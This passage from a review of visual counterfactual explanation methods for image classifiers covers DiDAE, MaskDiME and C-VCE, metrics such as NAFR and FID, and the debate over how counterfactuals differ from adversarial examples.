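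Bender and colleagues used DiDAE to examine a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars in ImageNet photographs. The classifier was linear and used features from DINOv3, a vision foundation model. The dictionary was a public set of 6,144 directions for a different foundation model, CLIP. The most active direction on these photographs corresponded to trains in general, so it does not help separate the two classes.

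To find directions that affect the decision, they fitted a linear copy of the classifier that used only a few directions. For each photograph, they decoded the edits that crossed the copy's boundary into pictures and ran the real classifier on them. They counted an edit only if the real classifier's label changed and encoding the picture again showed that it had moved in the intended direction.

Four directions passed. The first, which an automatic tool named "bin", changed the body of the car, so it was proper evidence for the label. Railway tracks came second, with 40 confirmed label changes, and graffiti third. Earlier research had reported that graffiti misleads classifiers of freight cars, but the tracks were a new finding. The edited pictures showed that the track direction produced a central view down a receding track, often with no car at all, and the classifier labelled the empty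 track "freight car".

The first author judged the tracks to be a misleading cue, and the researchers trained the classifier further on pictures in which only the tracks had changed. Average accuracy over four groups (freight and passenger cars, with and without tracks) rose from 96.4% to 97.2%. This is weak evidence that the training fixed the problem, because the classifier had previously misclassified 1 of 28 freight cars with tracks, and classifying that one photograph correctly would raise the average by 0.9 points.

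A test with a known answer gives better support for the ranking. Bender and colleagues selected training photographs so that a jet of water predicted "fireboat" rather than "lifeboat", and the water jet ranked first. Checking the decoded pictures mattered because a direction named "hertfordshire" crossed the linear copy's boundary 309 times, but only 4 of those edits passed every check, compared with 92 of 444 for the water jet.

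The freight-car pictures also show the limits of changing one coefficient. Many of the edits recomposed the whole scene instead of just adding rails. Bender and colleagues suspect that the two classes cover many separate kinds of scene, so the decoder has to jump between them, but they have not tested this.

### Masks, reflections and concept switches

MaskDiME, by Guo and colleagues, guides a diffusion model with the classifier's gradient but keeps the edit local by letting only the pixels with the largest gradients change, typically 5% or 10% of the picture. Unlike ACE, which computes its mask once, MaskDiME computes a new one at every denoising step, so the editable area can follow a mouth as it widens into a smile. MaskDiME runs more than 30 times faster than DiME, the method it extends. Guo and colleagues warn that noisy gradients may misplace the mask on datasets with many classes,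 such as ImageNet.

Luu and colleagues instead use a heatmap to find the region that matters most for the original label, and set the gradient to zero everywhere else, which they call pruning. The pruned gradient never points away from the full one, because their dot product is the squared length of the pruned gradient. Small steps therefore still favour the target label, but the search needs more of them. Their method doesn't need a robust classifier, but a version of their own objection to DVCE applies to it. The method gives the diffusion model the name of the target class as text, so fluffy fur on a "Persian cat" could come from what the diffusion model has learned about Persian cats.

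*Looking in the Mirror* (Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues, 2025) works in the classifier's feature space and treats the decision boundary as a mirror. If the boundary is flat, reflection moves a point straight toward the nearest boundary point and then the same distance beyond it. In the two-pixel example, this takes (100, 150) to (66.4, 105.2) and changes the score from 140 to −140. The new point is as far inside the other class as the original was inside its own, but it still lies along the shortest path to the boundary, so whether the change is meaningful depends on the features.

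*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) introduces C-VCE, a method that trains a diffusion model's denoising network to predict named attributes, such as "smiling" and "young", in its middle layer and to use them when it removes noise. A user changes "smiling" from 0 to 1, and the rest of the network changes the image to match. A mask protects regions that have little effect on the attribute.

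Switching a named attribute does not always work. When Oueslati and colleagues tried to add beards to women in celebrity photographs, C-VCE produced the intended label in 1.3% of cases. A version of DVCE succeeded in 74.8%, but with visible artefacts. The researchers see C-VCE's behaviour as respecting correlations in the training data, where bearded women are very rare. This is a serious limit for someone investigating a classifier, because finding out whether it uses beards to decide a person's sex requires changing the beard and leaving everything else alone, which C-VCE hardly ever does.

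### The red shirt in attribute space

Turning the red shirt blue changed the pixels by an L2 length of 79. If the shirt covered half as much of the photograph, the length would fall to about 56, although a person would describe the change in the same words. In a dictionary with a direction for shirt colour, either change is one step along that direction. A faint pattern spread over the whole photograph may have no direction of its own, in which case the search cannot select it.

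The nearest change now depends on the dictionary. Suppose a linear classifier gives a red, short-sleeved T-shirt a margin of 1 over the next label. Changing the shirt from red to blue lowers the margin by 1.25, and changing the sleeves from short to long lowers it by 2. If each of these changes has length 1, changing only the colour reaches the boundary at a distance of $1/1.25 = 0.8$, and changing only the sleeves reaches it at $1/2 = 0.5$.

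| Dictionary | Distance by colour | Distance by sleeves | Nearest single change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and sleeves, each of length 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | longer sleeves |
| Red to blue has length 0.5 instead | 0.4 | 0.5 | bluer shirt |
| Colour only | 0.8 | none | bluer shirt |

Every row uses the same classifier, so a user who learns only that a bluer shirt would have changed the label cannot tell whether colour matters more than sleeves.

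Someone has to choose the scale for each attribute. Wachter and colleagues divided each variable by its typical spread, and the same could work for attributes. DiDAE sets its limits for each direction from the most extreme values in a set of real images, so one unusual photograph can determine how far every edit along that direction goes.

The choice of directions also affects what counts as a single change. If one direction makes a shirt bluer and its sleeves longer, and another makes it bluer and its sleeves shorter, the two can describe the same shirts as separate directions for colour and sleeve length, but changing the colour alone takes two steps. Bender and colleagues found this problem in synthetic pictures of a square on a background. The directions of greatest variation captured the square's position but mixed its horizontal and vertical coordinates, because variance does not determine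 which axes a person would name.

Attributes missing from the dictionary are harder to notice. If a classifier recognised lab coats by a faint weave that no direction represents, every edit might leave the label unchanged. The boundary would seem far away in attribute space, even though an invisible change to the pixels could still cross it. DiDAE found the railway tracks because a dictionary built by others already had a direction for them.

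## Testing whether a counterfactual image shows a meaningful change

Two methods can return different pictures for the same photograph and classifier, so researchers need a way to decide which one explains more. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) notes that evaluation procedures vary widely and often consist of looking at individual examples and running small user studies. Automatic scores are easier to compare, but an adversarial example can do well on most of them.

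### Validity and proximity

A counterfactual is valid if it changes the model's label. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026), a review, gives a common way to score a method that returns $k$ counterfactuals for an input $x$:

$$\text{validity} = \frac{|\{c \in C : f(c) \neq f(x)\}|}{k},$$

where $C$ is the set of distinct counterfactuals. A stricter version requires the intended label, not just a different one. Proximity is the distance between the counterfactual and the original, and shorter is better.

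If turning the red shirt blue and adding the faint pattern each change the photograph's label, both changes are valid. But the pattern is a much smaller change, with an L2 length of about 1.5 compared with 79 for the blue shirt, so it ranks higher however we weight validity and length.

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* that the smallest change is the wrong goal. If a face is already on the boundary between "smiling" and "serious", faint changes to unrelated pixels are enough to flip the label, but a clear change to the mouth would be easier to understand. They start instead from criteria that William Swartout and Johanna Moore proposed for expert systems in 1993. An explanation should reflect what the model does, be easy to understand, and contain enough information to act on.

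### Realism scores

FID, the realism score that Boreiko and colleagues used, compares two sets of pictures by the averages $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of their activations in an image network:

$$\|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|_2^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\bigl(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\bigr).$$

If a method returned every photograph unaltered, comparing its outputs with the originals would give an FID of zero. Comparing the outputs with a separate set of real photographs removes this advantage, but images with invisible changes still score well, as they do on perceptual distances such as LPIPS.

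FID also scores a whole set of pictures, so it cannot show whether any one of them is realistic. Höltgen, Schut and colleagues (2021), in *DeDUCE*, needed a score for single pictures of handwritten digits and found no consensus on how to measure realism. They chose AnoGAN, an anomaly-detection method that searches for the closest picture a generator can produce and measures the remaining difference. It rated a real digit as more realistic than a handwritten letter about 91% of the time, and as more realistic than a picture of clothing 99.8% of the time. They call these only general sanity checks, since a counterfactual digit differs much less from a real digit than a picture of clothing does.

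A catalogue of evaluation measures from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists two main ways to test whether a counterfactual is close to the data manifold. One is to check whether it is an outlier, and the other is to measure its distance from training data. *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026) gives a formula of the second kind, called implausibility:

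$$\text{implausibility}(x') = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d(x', x_i),$$

where $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ are the training examples of the target class.

This measure can hardly detect an adversarial example when it uses pixel distance. Two ordinary photographs are typically about 130 apart in L2 distance, and a change of length 1.5 can move the average distance by at most 1.5. A cat photograph with an invisible change towards "dog" is therefore about as far from real dog photographs as the unaltered one is, and the real dog photographs are also far from one another.

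An unrealistic image can even score better on average distance than a real member of the target class. Suppose the class has three training images, each black except for one white pixel in a different place. The average L2 distance from one of these images to all three, including itself, is 0.94. A blurred image with all three pixels at a third of full brightness has an average distance of only 0.82.

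### Scores for sparse changes

Other measures reward changes that affect few things. For their sparsity score, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues use a network that estimates attributes such as hair colour and age, and record the differences $\Delta$ between the original and the counterfactual. The score is

$$1 - \frac{\text{average of the other } |\Delta_k|}{\text{largest } |\Delta_k|}.$$

If the estimate for "smiling" changes by 0.8 and the estimates for three other attributes change by 0.1 each, the score is 0.875. If every change is a hundredth of that size, the score is the same. An invisible edit with a tiny effect on one attribute can therefore get a nearly perfect score.

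Their diversity score for two counterfactuals of the same picture is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the two sets of attribute changes. This score also doesn't depend on the size of the changes, so two adversarial examples with faint, unrelated side effects on the attributes could score close to 1.

*Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) describes a measure called COUT, though it acknowledges that scoring counterfactuals is arguably very subjective. COUT copies the altered pixels into the original image a few at a time and tracks the classifier's scores for the old and new labels. The result is high if the classifier switches to the new label after only a few pixels have changed. This favours compact changes, so an adversarial attack that alters only a handful of pixels could also get a high result.

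### Checking against a second classifier

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues detect adversarial changes directly by training a second classifier, starting from different random weights, to reproduce the first one's outputs. The non-adversarial rate (NA) is the share of successful counterfactuals to which the second classifier also assigns the target label. The idea is that a change exploiting an accident of one network's weights should not work on the other.

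They tested it on face photographs, adding a mark like a copyright tag in one corner so that the mark predicted whether the person was smiling. DiME, one of the diffusion methods, changed the classifier's label on 88.5% of faces, but the copy gave the same label on only 12.4% of those. ACE, which attacks the classifier through a denoiser, changed the label on 34.0%, and the copy gave the same label on 55.9% of those.

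NA can be high for a method that rarely succeeds. On synthetic pictures of a square, ACE changed the label in 3.4% of cases, and the copy agreed every time. The 2026 paper on DiDAE, by Bender and colleagues, therefore also reports the non-adversarial flip rate (NAFR), which counts failures as well:

$$\text{NAFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\bigl[f(x_i') = y'\bigr]\;\mathbb{1}\bigl[f_{\text{copy}}(x_i') = y'\bigr].$$

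Each bracket equals 1 if the classifier gives the target label $y'$ and 0 otherwise, so only pictures that change both classifiers' labels count.

In the two-number example, the score is $x_1 + 20x_2$ for a visible and a faint feature, and the input is (1, 0). Going twice as far as the nearest boundary point leads to about (0.995, −0.1), a nearly invisible change. If $x_2$ never varies in the training data, the copy's weight on it is left over from its random start. With a weight of 3, the copy's score is about 0.7, so its label stays the same and the test correctly rejects the counterfactual. But if $x_2$ does vary in real images, the copy should learn a weight close to 20. Even with a weight of 19, its score is about −0.9, so its label changes and the test accepts the nearly invisible change.

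So the test can filter out accidents of training, but not invisible patterns that both networks have learned. The same is true of a measure in *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes*. This measure replaces one classifier's answer with the probability of the label given the training data, which in effect averages over many networks that fit the data.

A good counterfactual can also fail this test because it stops at the boundary. If a search removes the visible feature and stops at (−0.01, 0), a copy of the model with the score $x_1 + 20x_2 + 0.02$ still gives the old label. Methods that continue well past the boundary therefore have an advantage, whether or not their changes are more meaningful.

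An experiment on the synthetic squares supports the test's intended use. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues' method, the smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE), had an NA of 96.1%. When they removed the diffusion model that keeps its changes realistic, NA fell to 41.4%. However, SCE searches for counterfactuals using a copy of the classifier trained to have smoother gradients. Its counterfactuals are therefore likely to work on another copy too, so the test probably favours SCE over methods that use the original classifier's gradients.

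### The DiDAE benchmark

For the DiDAE paper, Bender and colleagues compared six methods on three classifiers with known flaws. Each classifier's training data contained an irrelevant feature that nearly always predicted the label. The background's brightness predicted the brightness of a small square, a person's sex predicted whether they were blond, and the hospital that supplied a tissue sample predicted whether it contained a tumour.

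They also measured whether the counterfactuals could help repair these classifiers:

1. Generate counterfactuals, and discard those that did not change the label or that look like outliers.
2. Have a teacher decide whether the feature that defines the class has changed. The teacher is usually another classifier, trained on data without the misleading correlation.
3. If that feature has not changed, add the picture to the training data with its original label.
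4. Train the classifier further, and test it on real pictures in which the irrelevant feature no longer predicts the label.

Gain is the percentage reduction in error. For example, if accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, error falls from 40% to 20%, which is a gain of 50%.

| Method | NAFR, squares | NAFR, blond hair | NAFR, tissue | Gain, squares | Gain, blond hair | Gain, tissue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
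| DAE | 0.0 | 53.6 | 41.8 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 12.5 |
| DiME | 8.0 | 19.5 | 49.5 | 69.1 | 16.0 | −3.9 |
| ACE | 1.2 | 25.0 | 19.0 | 38.8 | 7 to 8 | 7.4 |
| FastDiME | 6.9 | 8.4 | 34.6 | 66.3 | 13.1 | 15.3 |
| SCE | 92.1 | 96.5 | 43.0 | 90.6 | 23.4 | 22.2 |
| DiDAE | 81.9 | 58.9 | 58.3 | 77.0 | 35.5 | 35.0 |

All figures are percentages. DAE is a diffusion autoencoder that makes the same kind of edit to every picture for a given classifier, and FastDiME is a faster version of DiME.

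For blond hair, the copy agreed with 19.9% of DiME's successful changes and 32.7% of ACE's. Dividing NAFR by these rates suggests that ACE changed the original classifier's label on about three-quarters of faces and DiME on nearly all of them, so DiME would have almost perfect plain validity. These estimates are approximate because NAFR counts the best attempt per face, while NA counts every successful attempt.

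Bender and colleagues also show every method's results for sixteen faces, drawn at random and not filtered. They report that DiME and ACE changed most labels through low-contrast edits. SCE changed labels reliably, but often by adding masks and textures that do not belong on a real face. Its NAFR was still 96.5%, because the rate counts unrealistic edits as successes if they change both classifiers' labels.

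Bender and colleagues viewed changes of this sort more favorably in their 2025 paper. SCE made faces less "smiling" by covering the smile with heavy make-up or by outlining the face in black without touching the mouth, and they presented this as evidence that SCE can reveal several strategies in one classifier. Both readings could be right. A black outline is not a serious expression, but if it reliably changes the label, it shows something the classifier responds to.

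NAFR can also count a meaningful edit as a failure. Suppose a classifier gives equal weight to hair colour and sex, and each contributes +1 or −1 to the score. For a dark-haired man the score is −2, and changing only his hair to blond raises it to 0, a tie. According to Bender and colleagues, many of DiDAE's edits visibly changed the hair or sex but failed because the other feature still counted toward the old label.

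The team behind the benchmark has a stake in the result because it developed DiDAE, and its first author also led the work on SCE, the other leading method. The team ran the other methods with their published default settings. DiME, ACE and SCE had only one run each on faces and tissue, while DiDAE had four. The researchers acknowledge that the network they used to score sparsity and diversity on faces was trained on the same annotations as DiDAE's dictionary, which favours DiDAE on those measures. NAFR and gain do not depend on that network.

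Bender and colleagues consider gain the most important metric because its final measurement uses real pictures. Gain and NAFR often differ, with one high when the other is low. DAE's counterfactuals for blond hair usually worked on the copy but hardly improved the classifier. On the squares, DiME's NAFR was only 8.0%, but its gain was 69.1%. Bender and colleagues note that a few reasonable pictures may be enough to repair a classifier on simple data.

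They also claim that an edit without visible meaning cannot raise the gain, because the classifier learns nothing from it. This may be too strong, since adding an invisibly altered picture to the training data with its original label is essentially adversarial training, which can change what a classifier relies on. Some of DiME's gain on the squares might come from this effect.

A high gain also does not guarantee that a person could see what changed, because the teacher is usually a classifier. In one comparison, the researchers acted as the teacher and judged groups of DiDAE's edits from collages. The gain on the squares was about the same as with the automatic teacher (80.1% and 79.2%), but for blond hair it fell from 32.7% to 20.9%. They attribute the drop to judging edits in groups, since one verdict then applies to both good and bad edits.

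### When a realistic picture hides the reason

Suppose a classifier labels a garment "lab coat" whenever there is a sink in the background, because most of its training photographs of lab coats came from laboratories. Starting from a photograph of a raincoat, a search with a strong generator might produce a realistic picture of a white coat in a laboratory with a sink. The label would change, and a second classifier trained on the same photographs would probably agree with the new label. But a viewer would wrongly assume that the white coat, rather than the sink, had changed the label.

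A raincoat with a crude sink smeared into the background would score worse for realism but explain the classifier better. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues similarly argue that a low-quality image that correctly reveals the features a classifier uses is more useful than a high-quality one that does not. A method could even ignore the original image and always return the same photograph of a real lab coat. The DiDAE paper notes that a typical example of the target class gets a perfect NAFR. Requiring proximity to the original would rule out this trick, but proximity also favours invisible changes.

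*Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023), by Altmeyer and colleagues, measures plausibility and faithfulness separately. Their method, ECCCo, uses the classifier as a rough generator. It starts from random values and repeatedly adjusts them to raise the classifier's score for a label, while adding a little noise. The resulting samples are inputs the classifier associates with that label. Unfaithfulness is a counterfactual's average distance from these samples, and implausibility is its average distance from real examples.

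ECCCo searches for a counterfactual that gets the target label, stays near the original and has a low "energy", which means a high score for the target. It also penalises uncertain predictions. In one set of results, Altmeyer and colleagues removed the energy term:

| | With energy term | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | 100% | 100% |
| Distance from the original | 2.05 | 1.10 |
| Unfaithfulness | 1.93 | 2.11 |
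| Implausibility | 0.77 | 1.02 |

The two versions could not be told apart by their validity scores, and the one with the better proximity score did worse on both of the other measures. However, the difference in unfaithfulness is small, not much more than the reported spread of 0.11 to 0.13.

If a classifier has learned what the target class looks like, samples drawn from it resemble real examples, and a faithful counterfactual will also be plausible. Samples from an ordinary image classifier may look like static. A faithful counterfactual could then be unrealistic too, and adding a generator would make it look better by hiding that the classifier hasn't learned what the class looks like.

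The unfaithfulness score can also fail to penalise a counterfactual for a visible change that had no effect on the label. Suppose a classifier's score is $20x_2$, so it ignores the visible feature $x_1$, and its samples are spread evenly between −1 and 1 along $x_1$. Starting from (1, 0.05), one counterfactual changes only the faint feature $x_2$ and ends at (1, −0.05). Another also reverses the visible feature and ends at (−1, −0.05). By symmetry, both are equally far from the samples on average, so they receive the same unfaithfulness score.

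Thibault Laugel and colleagues proposed a test that uses both the classifier and real data. *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (2019) calls a counterfactual unjustified if every continuous path from it to a training example of the new class leaves the region where the classifier assigns that class. Such a counterfactual lies in an isolated pocket that contains no real example of the class. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019) lists this connectedness, along with proximity and stability, as a property of a useful counterfactual.

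Adversarial examples need not lie in such pockets. With the score $x_1 + 20x_2$, the boundary is flat, and all inputs on one side of it get the same label. A straight line within that side therefore connects a point just past the nearest boundary point to every correctly classified real example of the other class, so the point passes the test. A deep network's boundary is more complicated, but if it runs close to the data manifold, a tiny step off the manifold may also lead into a large region that contains real examples of the other class.

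### What people learn from counterfactuals

In their user studies, Boreiko and colleagues and Augustin and colleagues asked participants whether images looked realistic and showed meaningful changes. People can say yes to both and still misunderstand the classifier. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) tested whether counterfactuals helped people identify the features a classifier used.

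One study used pictures of two abstract animals made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy. Leg position defined the class but was ambiguous in some pictures. In those, Stretchies were more likely to be red and Peekies blue, so colour gave extra information about the class. Block shape was also related to leg position but did not help classify the ambiguous pictures. Background colour was unrelated to the class.

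Because the researchers could change one attribute at a time, they could measure what the trained classifier actually used:

| Attribute | Label changed when only this attribute changed | Share of the score change it explained |
|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 93% |
| Animal colour | 7.1% | 75% |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 31% |
| Background colour | 2.6% | 1% |

Changing the background sometimes changed the label, but in no consistent direction. A single counterfactual with a bluer background could therefore be valid, visible and easy to describe, and still give a false idea of how the classifier usually works.

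In the main study, 240 people rated whether each attribute was relevant to the classifier. Each person saw one kind of explanation. Some saw rows of counterfactuals in which an animal gradually changed class. Others saw groups of pictures that shared an automatically discovered concept. The rest saw only a grid of 50 ordinary pictures, sorted by the classifier's score from "very certain" for one animal to "very certain" for the other.

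The grid worked better than the concepts. Counterfactuals did about as well as the grid overall, but they helped people identify some attributes more accurately. The 50 people in an earlier study had struggled to find both biases with the grid, so an easy task does not explain why the grid was hard to beat.

These counterfactuals also had an advantage over most of those for photographs, because no separate generator could influence how a Stretchy looked. Sixt and colleagues used an invertible network, which can exactly reconstruct a picture from its internal features. They moved the features in the direction that changed the classifier's score, then inverted the result. But one step in that direction could change several attributes at once, which may have made it harder to tell which of them mattered.

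Sixt and colleagues did not ask people to predict the classifier's answers, because participants in earlier research had done this poorly. They also decided against asking whether a classifier was ready for use, because people in their pilot studies approved even classifiers they knew were biased.

No comparable study has tested the methods in the DiDAE benchmark on people. The DiDAE paper says that a blinded study with unfiltered counterfactuals from every method would close a gap in its evaluation, because its automatic measures cannot distinguish a meaningful edit from an adversarial one that works on several classifiers. A heatmap study cited in the paper gives a reason not to rely on automatic measures alone. In that study, heatmaps helped people judge a classifier's decisions no better than the nearest training examples did, and the heatmaps' automatic scores barely predicted how useful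 they were.

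## What the nearest boundary point and its distance explain

Researchers have argued since 2017 about whether the nearest boundary point is an explanation, an attack or both. Comparing two methods' pictures doesn't settle whether the point explains anything, but the recoloured garment is a useful test of the researchers' arguments.

### The wrong distance and impossible worlds

Wachter and colleagues objected to using adversarial images as explanations because the usual distance measures favor small changes to many variables, and the results lie outside the space of real images.

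Their own distance, the L1 norm with each change divided by the variable's typical variation, doesn't make the blue shirt the nearest change. In a varied collection of photographs, every pixel value varies by a similar amount, say 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Dividing by 0.2 raises the recolouring's L1 length from 8,960 to 44,800 and the faint pattern's from 590 to 2,950, so the faint pattern is still about 15 times closer.

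Browne and Swift reply that a sparse change isn't enough. They cite Jiawei Su and colleagues, who allowed an attack to alter only one pixel. By Browne and Swift's account, that was enough in most cases to make a network give the picture at least one wrong label. A viewer can often find the altered pixel, but learning that a bright green dot on a sleeve would change the label doesn't explain anything about shirts. This refutes the idea that sparsity makes a change meaningful, although some other distance might do better.

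They also doubt that adversarial images are impossible. Manipulated pictures are common, and some adversarial images still fool networks after being printed and photographed with a cheap camera.

David Lewis's account of similarity suggests a better version of the objection. As Freiesleben summarises it, close worlds share the laws of nature, but a particular fact can differ without making them much less similar. Dyeing the shirt blue instead of red changes one such fact, and thousands of pixel values then change through ordinary optics. For the faint pattern to arise in an untouched photograph, thousands of sensor readings would have to shift in exactly the right directions by coincidence. So the world with the blue shirt may be closer to ours even though its photograph is farther from the original. However, an attack on the image file is also one particular fact, so Lewis's account makes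 the faint pattern remote if it arises by accident but not if someone adds it deliberately.

### What the input dimensions mean

Browne and Swift argue that the difference lies in what the input numbers represent. They draw on a review by Tim Miller, who found that in everyday explanations people contrast an event with one that did not happen, select a few causes, and adapt the explanation to the listener. The one-pixel change provides a contrast and a cause, but it doesn't suit any listener.

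Their remedy is to search over a network's hidden activations, if researchers can find out what these mean. In their invented example, a network labels a picture "building" because a unit that responds to hubcaps has an activation of 0.32. If the activation had been 0.87, the label would have been "car". They acknowledge that units with such a clear meaning seem to be the exception. Researchers have found a unit that responds to several kinds of sports ball, but also one that responds to cats, foxes and cars.

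The garment example partly supports their view. When the dimensions are shirt colour and sleeve length, the search can only return changes that a person can name. But an attack can use meaningful dimensions too. Freiesleben describes a loan applicant who gets the loan by falsely reporting two more pets than she has. The number of pets is meaningful to anyone, so having meaningful dimensions can't be what separates explanations from attacks.

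Browne and Swift could accept this case. They say a counterfactual based on race or gender still explains a hiring decision, even if it only justifies throwing the decision out. An applicant who learns that two more pets would have got her the loan has also learned a true, if absurd, fact about the bank's model.

### The perfect classifier

Freiesleben argues that counterfactuals and adversarial examples cannot be the same thing. A classifier that correctly labels every input that has a correct label would have no adversarial examples, because it would never misclassify an altered picture. It would still have counterfactuals, since a search starting from a handwritten 3 could find a similar-looking 9.

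He therefore defines a counterfactual as a closest input with a different label, whether or not that label is correct. An adversarial example must be misclassified, but it only has to lie within a chosen distance of the original. Other writers distinguish the two by purpose, since explanations are meant to show the change and attacks are meant to hide it. He objects that a definition should not depend on intentions. A seller who recolours a shirt to get past a filter and an auditor who recolours it to test the filter can produce the same picture.

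The perfect classifier shows that the definitions differ, but its counterfactuals need not be meaningful. Some pictures have no correct label, such as a shirt under so much static that people disagree about what it is. The classifier can give these pictures any label and still count as perfect in this argument. Heavy static can be as close to the original in L2 distance as the recolouring is, so the nearest boundary point might show static instead of another garment.

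Misclassification also separates the garment pictures differently from the way a person seeking an explanation would:

| Change | New label | Would people agree with the label? | Can people name the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint pattern on a lab coat | dressing gown | no | no |
| Red T-shirt turned blue | blouse | no | yes |
| White lab coat turned red | dressing gown | perhaps | yes |
| Faint pattern on a lab coat first labelled "bathrobe" | lab coat | yes | no |

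The blue T-shirt is misclassified, so by Freiesleben's definition it is adversarial if it lies within the chosen distance. The user can still learn from it that the classifier responds to colour. In the last row, an invisible change corrects the classifier's mistake of calling a coat a bathrobe. The result is not adversarial, but it would not help anyone understand why the classifier made that mistake. Freiesleben requires a counterfactual explanation to present the counterfactual in a way people can understand, but for images he counts displaying the picture as enough, and here the picture looks the same as the original.

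His definition also requires that a correct label exist. Browne and Swift distinguish predictions that anyone can check, such as whether a picture shows a tennis ball, from decisions that themselves establish the result, such as a bank's refusal. If nothing outside the bank's system determines who should get a loan, the application with the invented pets is not misclassified. To avoid this problem, Freiesleben suggests treating an adversarial change as a small change to a causally irrelevant feature that unjustifiably alters the result. Pets presumably have no effect on repayment, so the application would again count as adversarial. He concedes that causal models may be unsuitable for describing pixels.

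### A robust metric

Zaher and colleagues agree with Browne and Swift that adversarial images can be realistic, so leaving the data manifold cannot be what distinguishes adversarial examples from counterfactual explanations. But they argue that a distance can distinguish the two if it is measured in a robust network's features and the search is guided appropriately.

Freiesleben had already raised a problem with this view. Adversarial images look almost identical to the originals, so a well-justified distance measure should rank them as close, and the search will still return them. Because the faint pattern barely changes a robust network's features, the guidance probably accounts for much of the effect that Zaher and colleagues credit to the metric.

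Their result is also usually not the closest image with the new label, so Freiesleben would not call it a counterfactual in the strict sense. It shows one set of changes that alters the label, but some of those changes may be unnecessary.

### Claims that a boundary point can support

The weakest claim is that the model is sensitive at this input, and running the classifier once on the altered image can confirm it. If the label changes, at least one change of that size alters the classifier's output, regardless of how people interpret the change.

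Even this claim holds only for the numbers given to the network. Freiesleben distinguishes explanations and attacks that work on the model from those that work in the real world. Someone who wants to fool a postal service's digit reader has to print the altered digit, and the print quality, the angle or the service's camera may undo the change. Saving a photograph as a file may be enough to undo the smallest changes. Showing that a classifier is sensitive in use requires testing it on images that have been through the same steps as ordinary inputs.

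Showing that the model relies on a visible feature takes more argument. If an altered input is the closest one to the original with the new label under L1 or L2 distance, every change in it is necessary. Restoring any one changed variable to its original value would bring the input closer, so if the restored input still had the new label, the altered input would not have been the closest. Wachter and colleagues can therefore say that if a student's counterfactual changes her race, her treatment depends on her race. This argument can fail under L-infinity distance, where restoring one value may not reduce the distance.

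A search that finds only an approximate nearest point may change features that do not affect the model's output. Freiesleben gives the example of a loan applicant whose counterfactual also changes her sex, although the model ignores it. She would wrongly conclude that her sex had counted against her. The remedy is to restore each changed feature to its original value separately and run the model again.

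In a photograph, knowing that a pixel change is necessary for the new label explains very little. At the nearest boundary point of a linear classifier, restoring any altered pixel value loses the new label, even if the search altered all 150,528 values. To show that a classifier relies on a visible feature, an auditor has to change only that feature. If changing a shirt from red to blue also makes it darker, the auditor should also try a dark red shirt and a blue one as bright as the original, then repeat the test on many photographs.

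Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because each counterfactual describes only some of the facts on which a decision depends. In the law-school data, the same model produced counterfactuals that changed race for black students but, once race had to be 0 or 1, left it unchanged for white students.

The claim that the nearest boundary point explains why the image got its label can be false even when both weaker claims are true. In the two-number example, the input (1, 0) gets its whole score from the visible feature, but the nearest boundary point differs from the input almost only in the faint feature. The point therefore shows a way to change the label without showing which feature produced it.

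The nearest boundary point can mislead even when it changes a feature people can name. Suppose a classifier labels an image "lab coat" when its score is above 6.2, and a white colour adds 3, a collar adds 3 and a row of buttons adds 0.3. Removing the buttons lowers the score from 6.3 to 6.0 and changes the label, but the colour and the collar supplied 95% of the original score. It is true that the image would not have been called a lab coat without the buttons, but misleading to say that it was called a lab coat because of them. To explain why the classifier chose a label, one has to measure how much each feature contributed and say which other label it is being compared with.

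"Change this to get another result" is advice, so whether it works depends on the world as well as the model. Freiesleben imagines an applicant who learns that she needs a salary €5,000 higher and one fewer outstanding loan. By the time she has managed both, she may be five years older and the bank may refuse her because of her age, or it may have replaced the model. To be reliable, the advice must include a change she can make, a forecast of what else will change with it, and some assurance that the model will stay the same. It must also include a margin, because a small unfavorable change in another feature can reverse the new result for an input exactly at the boundary.

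### Distance as confidence or reliability

The distance to the boundary depends on both the leading label's lead and how quickly the scores change as the input moves, so it is an unreliable measure of how sure a classifier is. Suppose the leading label is 10 points ahead for one image, where the gradient of the lead has length 100, and 2 points ahead for another, where the gradient has length 10. If the boundaries are flat, they lie 0.1 and 0.2 away, so the image with the smaller lead is twice as far from the boundary.

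Others have used the distance to measure reliability. In 2020 Sharma and colleagues proposed scoring the robustness of individual predictions by the distance to the closest counterfactual. Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, object that this is a poor guide to disturbances nobody designed, such as noise and measurement errors. They propose measuring the probability that the label survives:

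$$P_r = 1 - \int_{f(x+x') \neq f(x)} p(x')\,dx',$$

where $x'$ is a disturbance and $p$ describes how likely each disturbance is for the input in question. (Their general formula also divides by the volume of the region where the label differs. This looks like a slip, because their sampling procedure and worked cases leave it out.)

One of their counterexamples is a rule that gives a label only when two features both exceed a threshold, so the boundary has a corner. With both thresholds at 0 and independent normal noise of standard deviation 1 in each feature, the chances work out as follows:

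| Input | Boundary distance | Chance that noise changes the label |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 10) | 1.0 | 16% |
| (1, 1) | 1.0 | 29% |
| (1.2, 1.2) | 1.2 | 22% |

The last input is farther from the boundary than the first but more likely to change label, because noise in either feature can move it across. The distance measures only the shortest path across the boundary, so it doesn't show whether there are others.

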